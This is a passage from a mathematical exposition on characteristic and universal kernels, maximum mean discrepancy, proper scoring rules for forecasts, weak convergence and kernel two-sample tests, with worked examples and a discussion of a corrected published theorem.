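As β approaches 2, the integral that determines C grows without limit because of the frequencies near 0, so C shrinks to zero. The weight at any fixed nonzero frequency disappears, and only frequencies very close to 0 still matter. At those frequencies, f_P(u) − f_Q(u) is approximately iu times the difference between the means, so in the limit the divergence depends only on that difference. For example, N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) have the same mean, and their divergence is 0.092 for β = 1, 0.041 for β = 1.9, 0.005 for β = 1.99 and zero for β = 2.

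### Strictly positive definite, universal and characteristic

Several similar conditions on kernels are easy to confuse. Each requires the sum Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), or the corresponding double integral, to be positive, but for a different set of weights.

| Condition on the kernel | The sum or integral must be positive for |
|---|---|
| Strictly positive definite | nonzero weights on finitely many outcomes |
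| Conditionally strictly positive definite | nonzero weights on finitely many outcomes that add up to zero |
| Integrally strictly positive definite | nonzero finite signed measures |
| Characteristic | nonzero finite signed measures of total mass zero |

An integrally strictly positive definite kernel satisfies the other three conditions, because its condition covers all the weights in the table. A characteristic kernel is conditionally strictly positive definite, but need not be strictly positive definite, as the three-outcome kernel shows. With finitely many outcomes, every signed measure is a finite list of weights, so "characteristic" and "conditionally strictly positive definite" mean the same thing.

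With infinitely many outcomes, a strictly positive definite kernel may not be characteristic. The sinc kernel is one example. It is strictly positive definite because the support of Λ contains an open set, which is sufficient according to Liu and colleagues. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2011) give another example in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*. Their kernel represents the outcomes 1, 2, 3, … by perpendicular vectors of length 1, and an extra outcome, 0, by the average of these vectors with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The point mass at 0 then has the same embedding as the distribution that gives outcomes 1, 2, 3, … those weights as probabilities, so the kernel is not characteristic. But the vector for 0 is not a combination of finitely many of the others. Every matrix of similarities between finitely many different outcomes is therefore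 strictly positive definite, so checking these matrices cannot show that the kernel is not characteristic.

Universality comes from learning theory. In 2001 Steinwart defined a continuous kernel on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded subset of ℝᵈ, as universal if functions in its RKHS can uniformly approximate every continuous function on that space to any accuracy. A learning algorithm that uses such a kernel can in principle learn any continuous relationship.

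On a compact space, a continuous kernel is universal exactly when it is integrally strictly positive definite. If the RKHS functions cannot approximate every continuous function, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem there is a nonzero signed measure ν under which every RKHS function has integral zero. The embedding of ν is then zero, and so is the double integral of the kernel with respect to ν. Conversely, if this double integral is zero for some nonzero ν, every RKHS function has integral zero under ν. So does every limit of such functions, which means the limits cannot include all continuous functions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues extended this result to spaces such as ℝᵈ, for kernels whose functions k(x, ·) are continuous and tend to zero far away. In their version, a universal kernel only has to approximate the continuous functions that tend to zero.

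Universal kernels in either of these senses are therefore characteristic. However, some authors call a kernel on ℝᵈ universal if it can approximate continuous functions on each bounded region separately. The sinc kernel is universal in this weaker sense but is not characteristic.

The difference between integrally strictly positive definite kernels and characteristic ones comes down to a constant. If ν has total mass M,

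∬ (k(x, y) + 1) dν(x) dν(y) = ∬ k(x, y) dν(x) dν(y) + M².

If M is not zero, the right-hand side is positive. If M is zero, adding 1 to the kernel has no effect. Hence, as Steinwart and Ziegel prove, a bounded kernel k is characteristic exactly when k + 1 is integrally strictly positive definite. For example, adding 1 to the three-outcome kernel makes it strictly positive definite. But adding 1 to the sinc kernel does not make it characteristic, because adding a constant to a kernel does not change the MMD.

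For the most common kernels on ℝᵈ, these distinctions disappear. The frequency formula holds for every finite signed measure, so a bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel that is characteristic is also integrally strictly positive definite. Radial kernels are mixtures of Gaussian kernels of different widths, possibly including an infinitely wide one, which is constant. The 2011 paper by Sriperumbudur and colleagues shows that a radial kernel satisfies all the conditions in the table unless it is constant.

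### Sums and products

The squared MMD of k₁ + k₂ is the squared MMD of k₁ plus that of k₂, so if either kernel is characteristic, the sum is too. Adding a small positive multiple of a characteristic kernel to any bounded kernel therefore makes it characteristic.

Kernels can be multiplied in two ways, with different rules for when the product is characteristic. The first way multiplies the values of two kernels at the same pair of outcomes, as in exp(−(x − y)²/2) cos(x − y). In 2010 Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that if both kernels on ℝᵈ are bounded, continuous and translation-invariant, the product is characteristic whenever one factor is characteristic and the other is not zero. This is because the product of two waves is a mixture of waves whose frequencies are the sum and the difference of the original ones. Multiplying by the cosine kernel shifts the Gaussian kernel's weight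 over frequencies by 1 in each direction, which leaves no range of frequencies without weight.

The second kind of product combines kernels for different parts of an outcome, such as the weather in two towns. This product may not be characteristic even if both kernels are. Suppose each town is either warm, coded as 1, or cold, coded as −1. For a single town, the kernel xy is characteristic because the mean determines the chance of warm weather. The product kernel for the two towns is x₁y₁x₂y₂, and its MMD is the absolute difference between the two forecasts' averages of X₁X₂, which depend only on how often the towns have the same weather. The MMD is therefore zero between a forecast that both towns will certainly be warm and a forecast that both will certainly be cold.

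Steinwart and Ziegel explain why the product kernel is not characteristic. The double integral of a product kernel under a product of signed measures is the product of the two factors' double integrals. The kernel xy has a double integral of zero for the measure that gives weight 1 to both warm and cold. This measure has total mass 2, so it does not prevent the kernel from being characteristic for a single town. But its product with a nonzero measure of mass zero for the other town has both mass zero and a double integral of zero, so the product kernel is not characteristic. On compact metrizable spaces with at least two points each, the product of two continuous kernels is characteristic exactly when both factors are universal.

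Adding 1 to each factor solves the problem in the example. The product is then

(1 + x₁y₁)(1 + x₂y₂) = 1 + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₁y₁x₂y₂.

Its MMD compares the averages of X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂, which together determine the probabilities of all four combinations of weather.

### Circles, spheres and other compact spaces

On a compact space, an expansion of the kernel replaces the frequency test. Suppose that

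k(x, y) = Σ λᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(y), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the functions eᵢ are continuous and combinations of them approximate every continuous function. Suppose also that they are orthonormal, meaning that for some reference distribution that gives every open set positive probability, the average of eᵢeⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The numbers λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel. The squared MMD is

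MMD²(P, Q) = Σ λᵢ(E eᵢ(X) − E eᵢ(Y))².

Steinwart and Ziegel show that the kernel is universal exactly when every eigenvalue is positive. If one of the eᵢ is the constant function 1, the kernel is characteristic exactly when all the other eigenvalues are positive. The eigenvalue of the constant does not matter because a constant has the same average under every distribution. If another eigenvalue λⱼ is zero, we can multiply the reference distribution by 1 + aeⱼ, with a small enough to keep the result nonnegative. This changes the average of eⱼ but not of any other eᵢ, and since λⱼ is zero, the distance between the two distributions is zero.

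On a circle, the functions are sines and cosines. A continuous kernel that depends only on the angle t between two directions has the form Σ aₙ cos nt, summed over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is characteristic exactly when aₙ is positive for every n ≥ 1.

This explains why the version of the CRPS for wind directions that uses the angle between them is not strictly proper. If we measure the angle in radians, from 0 to π, it corresponds to the kernel

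π/2 − t = (4/π)(cos t + cos(3t)/9 + cos(5t)/25 + …),

in which all the even terms are missing. The forecast of half north and half south and the forecast of half east and half west differ only in the terms n = 2, 6, 10 and so on, so their divergence is zero.

A simple remedy is to replace the angle with the straight-line distance between the two directions, plotted as points on a circle of radius 1. This gives the energy score with β = 1 in the plane, which is strictly proper. A draw from one forecast is always √2 away from a draw from the other, while two draws from the same forecast are 1 apart on average. The divergence is therefore √2 − ½ − ½, or about 0.41.

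For outcomes on a sphere, a kernel that depends only on the angle θ between two points has the form Σ bₙPₙ(cos θ), where Pₙ is the nth Legendre polynomial and every bₙ is nonnegative. It is characteristic exactly when bₙ is positive for every n ≥ 1, and universal if b₀ is positive too. Strict positive definiteness requires only that bₙ be positive for infinitely many even and infinitely many odd n. A kernel with b₂ = 0 and all other coefficients positive is therefore strictly positive definite but not characteristic. Its kernel distance is zero between the uniform distribution and the distribution with density proportional to 1 + ½P₂(cos φ), where φ is the angle from the North Pole, although the second is twice as dense at the poles as at the equator.

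The coefficients may be hard to calculate, but Steinwart and Ziegel give a condition that doesn't require them. A kernel on the globe is characteristic if the same function of the angle also gives a strictly positive definite kernel on the sphere of one dimension higher. They report that all the parametric families in a table Gneiting published in 2013 meet this condition, so meteorologists can use any of them to build strictly proper scores for forecasts on the globe.

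Some compact spaces have no continuous characteristic kernel. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that one exists exactly when the space is metrizable, meaning that some metric generates its topology. Metrizability is necessary because, if k is a continuous characteristic kernel, the MMD between the point masses at x and y is a metric on the outcomes that varies continuously with x and y. On a compact space, any such metric generates the original topology.

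Conversely, every compact metrizable space has a sequence of continuous functions e₁, e₂, … with values between −1 and 1 whose linear combinations uniformly approximate every continuous function. The kernel Σ 2⁻ⁱeᵢ(x)eᵢ(y) is then characteristic. Closed and bounded subsets of ℝᵈ are metrizable, so forecasters will rarely encounter a compact space that isn't. An example of such a space is the set of all functions from the real line to [0, 1] with the topology of pointwise convergence.

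### Curves and distributions as outcomes

An outcome can also be a whole curve, such as the temperature throughout a day. Curves belong to infinite-dimensional spaces, where the frequency test does not apply even to the Gaussian kernel. The weight Λ would have to be the distribution of a frequency with infinitely many independent standard normal coordinates, but such a frequency has infinite length, so it does not belong to the space.

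*Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures* (Ziegel, Ginsbourger and Dümbgen, 2024) describes large classes of kernels for which a distance of zero still means that two distributions are equal. These include radial kernels on separable Hilbert spaces, where distances come from an inner product and some sequence of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. They also include kernels on Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily inner products, and on metric spaces of strong negative type, the condition that makes a score built from a distance strictly proper.

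For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) on a separable Hilbert space, we can prove the result without frequencies. Suppose that the double integral of some signed measure ν is zero. Its embedding is then zero at every point y:

∫ exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) dν(x) = 0.

Multiplying by exp(‖y‖²/2) turns this into ∫ exp⟨x, y⟩ dν′(x) = 0, where ν′ is ν multiplied by the positive function exp(−‖x‖²/2). The same equation holds for every multiple of y, so the measure that ν′ induces on the values of ⟨x, y⟩ has a moment generating function that is zero everywhere. That measure is therefore zero. A measure on a separable Hilbert space is zero if all its one-dimensional projections are zero, so ν′ = 0 and hence ν = 0. The kernel is therefore integrally strictly positive definite, and so is every mixture of Gaussian kernels that is not constant.

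Outcomes can themselves be distributions, such as the age distribution of a city's population. Ziegel and colleagues also give explicit kernels for this case. One way to build such a kernel starts with a continuous characteristic kernel on ℝᵈ, which maps each distribution to its mean embedding, a point in a separable Hilbert space. Applying the Gaussian kernel to these points gives exp(−MMD²(P, Q)/2) as the similarity between P and Q. Because different distributions have different mean embeddings, the new kernel is characteristic.

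### Kernels on features of a neural network

Comparing images pixel by pixel is often uninformative, so researchers commonly pass each image x through a neural network and apply a kernel k to the resulting list of features, g(x). The similarity of images x and y is then k(g(x), g(y)).

Suppose the network merges two different images a and b, so that g(a) = g(b). The squared MMD between the point masses on a and b is

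k(g(a), g(a)) + k(g(b), g(b)) − 2k(g(a), g(b)) = 0,

because all three similarities are equal. The kernel on images is therefore not characteristic, whatever k is. Using a Gaussian kernel on the features does not help. It guarantees only that a distance of zero means that the features g(X) and g(Y) have the same distribution, which can be true even if the images X and Y have different distributions.

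A neural network can easily merge different inputs, meaning that it maps them to the same features. For example, a common building block of neural networks replaces every negative number with zero. Applied to temperatures in degrees Celsius, it would map both −5 and −20 to 0, so moving any amount of probability between them would not change a forecast's distance from other forecasts. Any continuous network that maps all of ℝⁿ to fewer than n features must merge some inputs. However, the inputs that occur in practice may fill only a small part of ℝⁿ, and the network may map them all to different features. The kernel can then still be characteristic for distributions on that smaller set.

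If the differences between merged inputs matter, the rule for sums allows them to be restored by adding a small multiple of a characteristic kernel on the raw inputs. In the temperature example, adding 0.01 times a Gaussian kernel with a length-scale of one degree raises the distance between the point masses at −5 and −20 from zero to about 0.14. Sometimes the features are meant to merge inputs. A researcher may want two photographs that differ only in invisible noise to count as the same, in which case the kernel should be characteristic for distributions of the features but not of the pixels.

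## Zero distance and small distance

If a kernel is characteristic, an MMD of exactly zero means that two distributions are equal. Liu and colleagues point out that the characteristic property implies nothing about small nonzero values, so it is a weak reason to measure discrepancies with a kernel. Two distributions with an MMD of 0.001 may be nearly identical, or one may give probability 1 to an event to which the other gives probability 0.

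### Finitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, a small MMD does guarantee a small total variation distance. For the kernel on dry, showery and very wet weather, let a and b be the differences between the two forecasts' probabilities of dry and of very wet weather. The squared MMD is then a² + b². The total variation distance is at most |a| + |b|, which is at most √2 times the MMD. If the MMD is 0.01, the two forecasts' probabilities for any event therefore differ by at most about 0.0141.

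Every characteristic kernel on finitely many outcomes has such a constant, because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, but the constant may be large. If there are only two outcomes and their similarity is 0.9999, the total variation distance is about 71 times the MMD.

### Completely different distributions at a small distance

If k(x, x) is at most K for every x, the MMD is at most 2√K times the total variation distance, so distributions that are close in total variation are also close in MMD. The converse fails whenever there are infinitely many distinguishable outcomes. For example, under the Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, the MMD between the point masses at 0 and 0.01 is 0.01, but their total variation distance is 1.

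Steinwart and Ziegel proved that if the space of finite signed measures is infinite-dimensional, then for every characteristic kernel and every ε > 0, there are two distributions with a total variation distance of 1 and an MMD of at most ε. The space is infinite-dimensional for outcomes on the real line or on a circle, for example.

We can prove this by splitting a set of points at random. Choose 2n outcomes that lie in disjoint sets, and divide them at random into two groups of n. Let Q₁ be the uniform distribution on the first group and Q₂ the uniform distribution on the second. They share no outcomes, so their total variation distance is 1. If sᵢ is 1 for outcomes in the first group and −1 for the others, then

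MMD²(Q₁, Q₂) = (1/n²) Σ sᵢsⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all i and j.

For i ≠ j, the average of sᵢsⱼ over all possible splits is −1/(2n − 1). The average squared MMD is therefore

(1/n²) [ (2n/(2n − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − (1/(2n − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ],

where the second sum again runs over all i and j. That sum is never negative, because k is positive definite, and the first sum is at most 2nK. The average is therefore at most 4K/(2n − 1), and at least one split does no worse than the average. With K = 1 and 20,000 points, some split gives an MMD of at most 0.0142. With finitely many outcomes the proof breaks down, because n cannot grow without limit.

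Steinwart and Ziegel showed that such pairs exist near every distribution. For every distribution P and every δ between 0 and 1, there are two distributions within total variation distance δ of P that are exactly δ apart but have an MMD as small as we like.

### A ripple on the circle

Suppose the outcome is a wind direction x, measured as a fraction of a full turn. Let P be the uniform distribution, with density 1, and let Qⱼ have density 1 + cos(2πjx) for a whole number j ≥ 1. This density has j equally spaced peaks of height 2 and falls to 0 halfway between them.

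The integrated absolute difference between the densities is ∫ |cos(2πjx)| dx = 2/π for every j. The total variation distance is half of that, 1/π or about 0.32. The uniform forecast assigns a total probability of 50% to the sectors where the cosine is positive, but the wind comes from them 82% of the time.

To calculate the MMD, take a kernel that depends only on the angle between two directions. Its eigenfunctions include √2 cos(2πjx), with eigenvalue λⱼ. The average of this function is 0 under P and √2/2 under Qⱼ, while the averages of all the other eigenfunctions are the same under both. The eigenvalue formula for the MMD therefore gives

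MMD²(P, Qⱼ) = λⱼ (√2/2)² = λⱼ/2.

In their general version of this example, Steinwart and Ziegel give the value as the distance, but their eigenvalue formula shows that it is the squared distance.

If λⱼ = exp(−j²/2), the kernel is a constant multiple of a Gaussian kernel wrapped around the circle, with a length-scale of one radian, or 57 degrees. The kernel distance between point masses at two opposite directions is then 2.22.

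| Number of peaks, j | Angle between peaks | Total variation | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 180° | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 120° | 0.32 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.32 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.32 | 0.00000000001 |

The kernel is characteristic, so none of these distances is exactly zero. But under the kernel score with five peaks, a forecaster who reports the uniform distribution has an expected loss of half the squared MMD, which is less than one part in a million. Under the logarithmic score, her expected loss is 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, for every j.

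The MMD is small because the mean embedding averages the density over nearby directions. When the peaks are closer together than the width of the kernel, each average includes both peaks and troughs, which nearly cancel. The embedding of P is constant, and the embedding of Qⱼ differs from it by λⱼ cos(2πjt). With five peaks, this ripple has a height of 0.0000037.

The definition of the MMD as the largest difference in means leads to the same conclusion. The function cos(10πx) separates the two distributions well, since its average is 0 under P and 0.5 under Q₅. But its norm in the RKHS is about 366, and dividing the function by 366 to satisfy the limit on the norm reduces the difference in means to 0.0014.

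Narrowing the kernel to a length-scale of 0.2 radians makes the eigenvalues exp(−j²/50). This raises the MMD for five peaks from 0.0014 to 0.55, but the MMD for 25 peaks is still only 0.0014. For any continuous kernel that depends only on the angle between two points, the MMD tends to zero as the number of peaks grows. This is because k(x, x) = λ₀ + 2(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) is finite, so the eigenvalues must tend to zero.

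Kernels differ greatly in how fast their weight falls at high frequencies. The formulas that Waghmare and Ziegel give for the weights on the real line imply that the weight of a Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1 falls by a factor of 3 × 10²¹ between frequencies 1 and 10. The factor is about 50 for the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − y|), 100 for the CRPS, and 32 for the energy score with exponent 0.5. A small distance under the Gaussian kernel is therefore much weaker evidence that two densities agree in fine detail than a small distance under the other three.

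### Weak convergence on compact spaces

As j grows, the rippled distributions converge weakly to the uniform one, because the ripples narrow and the average of any continuous function approaches its average under the uniform distribution. By this standard, the MMD should tend to zero. A more reasonable requirement for a kernel is that MMD(Pₙ, P) tends to zero exactly when Pₙ converges weakly to P. Such a kernel is said to metrize weak convergence.

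If the kernel is bounded and continuous, it is easy to show that weak convergence makes the MMD tend to zero, because the squared MMD combines averages of the kernel over pairs of independent draws. Liu and colleagues call the converse, that weak convergence follows when the MMD tends to zero, "weak convergence control".

On a compact space, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that a bounded measurable kernel metrizes weak convergence if and only if it is continuous and characteristic. To see why these conditions suffice, suppose that MMD(Pₙ, P) tends to zero. Because the space is compact, every sequence of distributions has a weakly convergent subsequence. Let P′ be the limit of any weakly convergent subsequence of Pₙ. Since the kernel is continuous, MMD(Pₙ, P′) tends to zero along that subsequence. The triangle inequality then gives MMD(P, P′) = 0, so P′ = P because the kernel is characteristic.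 Every weakly convergent subsequence therefore has the limit P, so the whole sequence converges weakly to P.

Liu and colleagues omit the continuity condition when they restate the part about weak convergence control, but the condition is necessary. A counterexample is the Gaussian kernel on the interval from 0 to 1 with the roles of the points 0 and 1 swapped. This kernel is bounded, measurable and characteristic, but not continuous. Under its MMD, the point masses at 1/n converge to the point mass at 1, although they converge weakly to the point mass at 0.

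### Mass that escapes to infinity

The real line is not compact, and there a continuous characteristic kernel may fail. Let κ be the Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, let g(x) = |x|/(1 + x²), and define

k(x, y) = g(x)κ(x, y)g(y).

This is an instance of a construction by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. The function g is zero only at 0 and tends to zero at infinity. To show that k is characteristic, suppose that the double integral of k against ν is zero for some signed measure ν with total mass zero. This integral equals the double integral of κ against the measure gν. Since κ is integrally strictly positive definite, gν = 0. Hence ν can have mass only at 0, where g vanishes. Since the total mass of ν is zero, ν = 0.

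The point mass at 0 has the zero function as its embedding, so the MMD between the point masses at n and 0 is g(n). This is 0.5 for n = 1 and 0.01 for n = 100, and it tends to 0 as n grows, so the point masses at n converge in MMD to the point mass at 0. They do not converge weakly to any distribution, because all their probability escapes to infinity.

### A theorem and its correction

For a few years, a published theorem contradicted this example. In *Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf claimed that on every locally compact Hausdorff space, including ℝᵈ, the kernel distance metrizes weak convergence if and only if the kernel is continuous and characteristic. They later worked with Barp and Mackey on the paper that showed the claim to be wrong for non-compact spaces.

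The error was in a step that resembles the proof for compact spaces. Every sequence of distributions on the real line has a subsequence along which the average of f converges for every continuous function f that tends to zero at infinity. The original proof treated the limit as a probability distribution, but its total mass is below 1 if part of the probability escapes to infinity. For example, if Pₙ gives probability ½ each to 0 and n, the average of f tends to ½f(0), so the limit has mass ½.

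The corrected theorem concerns a locally compact Hausdorff space that is not compact, and a kernel whose RKHS contains only continuous functions that tend to zero at infinity. Such a kernel metrizes the weak convergence of probability distributions if and only if it is continuous and integrally strictly positive definite, which means that it separates all finite signed measures and not only probability distributions.

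The proof that the stronger condition is necessary uses distributions that spread out as they move off to infinity. Let Eₙ be the uniform distribution on n points so far apart that the similarity between any two of them is at most 1/n. If k(x, x) is at most K, the squared norm of the embedding of Eₙ is at most (K + 1)/n, which tends to zero. Suppose that the kernel is characteristic but some nonzero signed measure has embedding zero. After rescaling, and changing its sign if necessary, we can write this measure as A − B, where A is a probability distribution and B is a nonnegative measure with total mass b < 1 and the same embedding as A. The distributions B + (1 − b)Eₙ then converge to A in MMD, even though a share 1 − b of their probability moves off to infinity.

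The Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels on ℝᵈ meet the conditions of the corrected theorem, so they metrize weak convergence. Statisticians use Stein kernels to check whether a sample comes from a target distribution whose density they know only up to a constant. They construct the kernel so that the target has embedding zero, which makes the distance from the sample to the target easy to compute. But if all the functions in the RKHS also tend to zero at infinity, the theorem implies that the kernel does not metrize weak convergence.

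The condition at infinity cannot simply be dropped. Adding 1 to the kernel in the example above makes it integrally strictly positive definite without changing any MMD, so the new kernel still fails. Conversely, the kernel

κ(x, y) − κ(x, 0) − κ(0, y) + 1

has the same MMD as the Gaussian kernel κ and therefore metrizes weak convergence. But it gives the point mass at 0 the embedding zero, so it is not integrally strictly positive definite. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that Guilbart's thesis of 1978 had described, in a side remark, kernels on the real line that contradict the 2018 claim. The claim was therefore false by a published argument forty years before it reached the journal.

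Metrizing weak convergence gives a guarantee about sequences that approach a fixed distribution, but not about two distributions that both change. Under the Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, the average similarity between two draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s is 1/√(1 + 2s²). The squared MMD between two such distributions is at most twice this average, whatever their means. With s = 1,000, the MMD is below 0.04 even if the means are a million apart, because the distributions are so spread out that their embeddings are almost zero.

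### Energy kernels and moments

The distances |x − y|^β behind the energy score are unbounded, so these theorems do not apply to them. They also behave differently at long range. The CRPS divergence between the two normal distributions with means a million apart is about 999,000.

A small probability of a very distant outcome can add little to the CRPS divergence. Suppose the outcome is always 0, and a forecast gives probability p to the value n and the rest to 0. The divergence is then ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx = np². With n = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the divergence is only 0.01, although the forecast has a mean of 10 instead of 0. If n grows and p = n^(−3/4), the divergence tends to zero while the mean of the forecast grows without limit.

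Rosenzweig, Slepčev and Wang (2026) show in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Energy Kernels* that, for β between 0 and 2 and distributions with a finite average of |X|^(β/2), convergence in MMD implies weak convergence. It also implies convergence of the average of |X|^r for every positive r below β/2. For the CRPS, β = 1, so the result about averages holds for every positive r below one half.

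The limit β/2 is exact, because convergence in MMD does not control the moment of order β/2 itself. Modeste and Dombry conjectured this, and Rosenzweig and colleagues confirmed it with a counterexample. The counterexample spreads the probability over many scales, because a single distant outcome is not enough. In the example with probability p on n, the average of √|X| is p√n, which is the square root of the CRPS divergence, so the two tend to zero together. For β = 1, the counterexample puts probability C·2^(−i/2) on the outcome 2^i for i = 1, …, n, and the rest on 0, with C = 0.4n^(−3/4).

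Each of the n outcomes adds C to the average of √|X|, so the average is nC = 0.4n^(1/4), which grows without limit. The divergence from the point mass at 0 is the integral of the squared difference between the CDFs. On the interval from 2^(i−1) to 2^i, the probability of exceeding a given value is at most 3.42C·2^(−i/2), so the interval adds at most 5.9C² to the integral. The total is at most 5.9(n + 1)C², which tends to zero like n^(−1/2). The divergence shrinks slowly, though. For n = 10,000, the bound is still about 0.009, and the largest outcome is 2^10,000.

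A small distance is more informative when extreme outcomes are known to be limited. If both distributions on ℝᵈ have second moments below a known bound, Rosenzweig and colleagues' inequality for β = 1 limits the Wasserstein distance to at most a constant times MMD^(2/(2d+5)). To halve this limit, the MMD must fall by a factor of about 11 in one dimension and about 5,800 in ten. The true Wasserstein distance may be much smaller than the limit, but in ten dimensions the inequality guarantees little even when the MMD looks tiny.

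### Tails

A small score divergence is also poor evidence about the tails of a distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that for proper scoring rules in general, not only kernel scores, a forecast with a different tail from the truth can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best one.

The argument mixes a little of another distribution into the truth. Let Q be the true distribution, let R have a heavier tail, and let the forecast be P = (1 − ε)Q + εR. However small ε is, the far tail of P is that of R. Suppose that the relevant expected scores are finite. If outcomes followed P, an honest forecast would score at least as well as Q, so S(P, P) ≤ S(Q, P). Expected scores average over the outcome distribution, so this inequality becomes

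(1 − ε)S(P, Q) + εS(P, R) ≤ (1 − ε)S(Q, Q) + εS(Q, R).

Propriety also gives S(P, R) ≥ S(R, R). Substituting this and rearranging yields

d(P, Q) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) d(Q, R).

The right-hand side tends to zero as ε does. For a kernel score, the divergence is exactly ε²d(Q, R), because P − Q = ε(R − Q).

Suppose Q is N(0, 1), R is a Cauchy distribution and ε = 0.01. Under P, the chance of an outcome more than 10 units from zero is about 1 in 1,600. Under Q it is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so such an outcome never occurs in practice. The CRPS divergence between Q and R is about 0.125, so a forecaster who reports P loses only 0.000012 in expected CRPS, compared with an expected score of 0.564 for an honest report.

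For the log score, d(Q, R) is infinite in this example, so the general bound is useless. But the density of P is at least 0.99 times that of Q everywhere, so the expected loss from reporting P when Q is true is at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If P is true and the forecaster reports Q, her expected log score is infinite, because the squared outcome has an infinite mean under P. The CRPS divergence is symmetric, so the expected loss under CRPS is 0.000012 in both directions.

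Asking forecasters for a number that describes the tail, instead of a whole distribution, does not solve the problem. One such number is the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. The index of a mixture is the largest index among its components. Suppose some score for reported indices had its lowest expected value only at the true index. For every positive ε, the mixture P has the index of R, so reporting that index would have a lower expected score under P than reporting the index of Q. As ε tends to zero, the expected scores under P approach those under Q. The expected score under Q would therefore be no higher for reporting the index of R than for reporting the index of Q, which contradicts the assumption.

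*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens Brehmer and Strokorb's result. It argues that when two forecasters both have the wrong tail, a score designed to judge tails would not show which forecaster is better. It also argues that a proper score has no advantage for this purpose if it can only separate the right tail from all wrong ones. The problem also affects machine-learning models that predict whole distributions. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates such models by proper scores, warns that two models whose expected scores differ only slightly may not have similar tails.

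## What samples can show

So far we have calculated distances between distributions that we could write down. In practice we usually have only n draws x₁, …, xₙ from P and m draws y₁, …, yₘ from Q, and have to estimate the MMD from them.

### Two estimators of the squared MMD

The simplest estimator puts the empirical distributions of the two samples in place of P and Q:

MMD_b² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

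where each sum runs over all i and j. This is the exact squared MMD between the two empirical distributions, so it is never negative. With a characteristic kernel it is zero only if every value makes up the same share of both samples. Two samples of temperatures will practically never match in this way, so the estimate is positive even if P = Q.

The estimator is biased upwards because the first two sums compare each draw with itself. A draw is usually more similar to itself than to another draw, so these terms raise the average similarity within each sample. The expected excess over the squared MMD is

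(E k(X, X) − E k(X, X′))/n + (E k(Y, Y) − E k(Y, Y′))/m.

For two samples of n draws each from N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with length-scale 1, the excess is 0.845/n. With n = 100, the estimated MMD is typically about 0.09, although the true distance is zero.

The unbiased estimator leaves out the comparisons of a draw with itself:

MMD_u² = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

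where the first two sums now run over i ≠ j. Its expectation is exactly the squared MMD, so when P = Q it must sometimes be negative. Suppose it rains on 6 of 10 days at one weather station and on 4 of 10 at another, and the kernel is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 for different ones. The biased estimate is 0.08. The unbiased estimate is −0.027, because two different days at the same station had the same weather in 46.7% of cases, and days at different stations in 48%.

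Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, bounded the error of the biased estimator. If the kernel takes values between 0 and K, then

|MMD_b − MMD| ≤ 2√(K/n) + 2√(K/m) + ε

with a probability of at least 1 − 2 exp(−ε²nm/(2K(n + m))). For 1,000 draws per side and K = 1, the error is at most 0.25 with 95% probability. Four times as many draws halve this bound, and the dimension of the outcomes does not appear in it.

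The error in the estimated squared distance shrinks faster when P and Q are equal. Each sample's mean embedding differs from the true one by an amount of order 1/√n, so sampling changes the true distance D by an amount r of at most that order. The squared distance then changes by 2Dr + r². When D is positive, the first term dominates, and the error is of order 1/√n and approximately normal. When D is zero, only r² remains, so the error is of order 1/n. Its limiting distribution is then an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, with weights that depend on the unknown P.

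### Testing whether two distributions are equal

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that P = Q and rejects it if the estimated distance exceeds a threshold. The level of the test, often 5%, is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting when the distributions are equal. The test's power against a particular pair of different distributions is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis for that pair.

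Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that works for every distribution. With n draws on each side and level α, the test rejects if

MMD_b ≥ √(2K/n) (1 + √(2 log(1/α))).

The factor √(2K/n) is an upper bound on the average of MMD_b when P = Q, and the rest of the threshold allows for random variation around that average. For n = 1,000, K = 1 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0447 × 3.448 = 0.154.

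This threshold is higher than the MMD of 0.13 between N(0, 1) and N(0.3, 1) under the Gaussian kernel, so a test with 1,000 draws per side may not detect a mean shift of 0.3. A normal approximation puts its power at about 16%. The threshold falls to 0.13 only at about 1,400 draws per side. The same paper's distribution-free threshold for the unbiased estimator is much higher. With 1,000 draws, the estimated squared MMD must reach 0.22, or a distance of 0.47.

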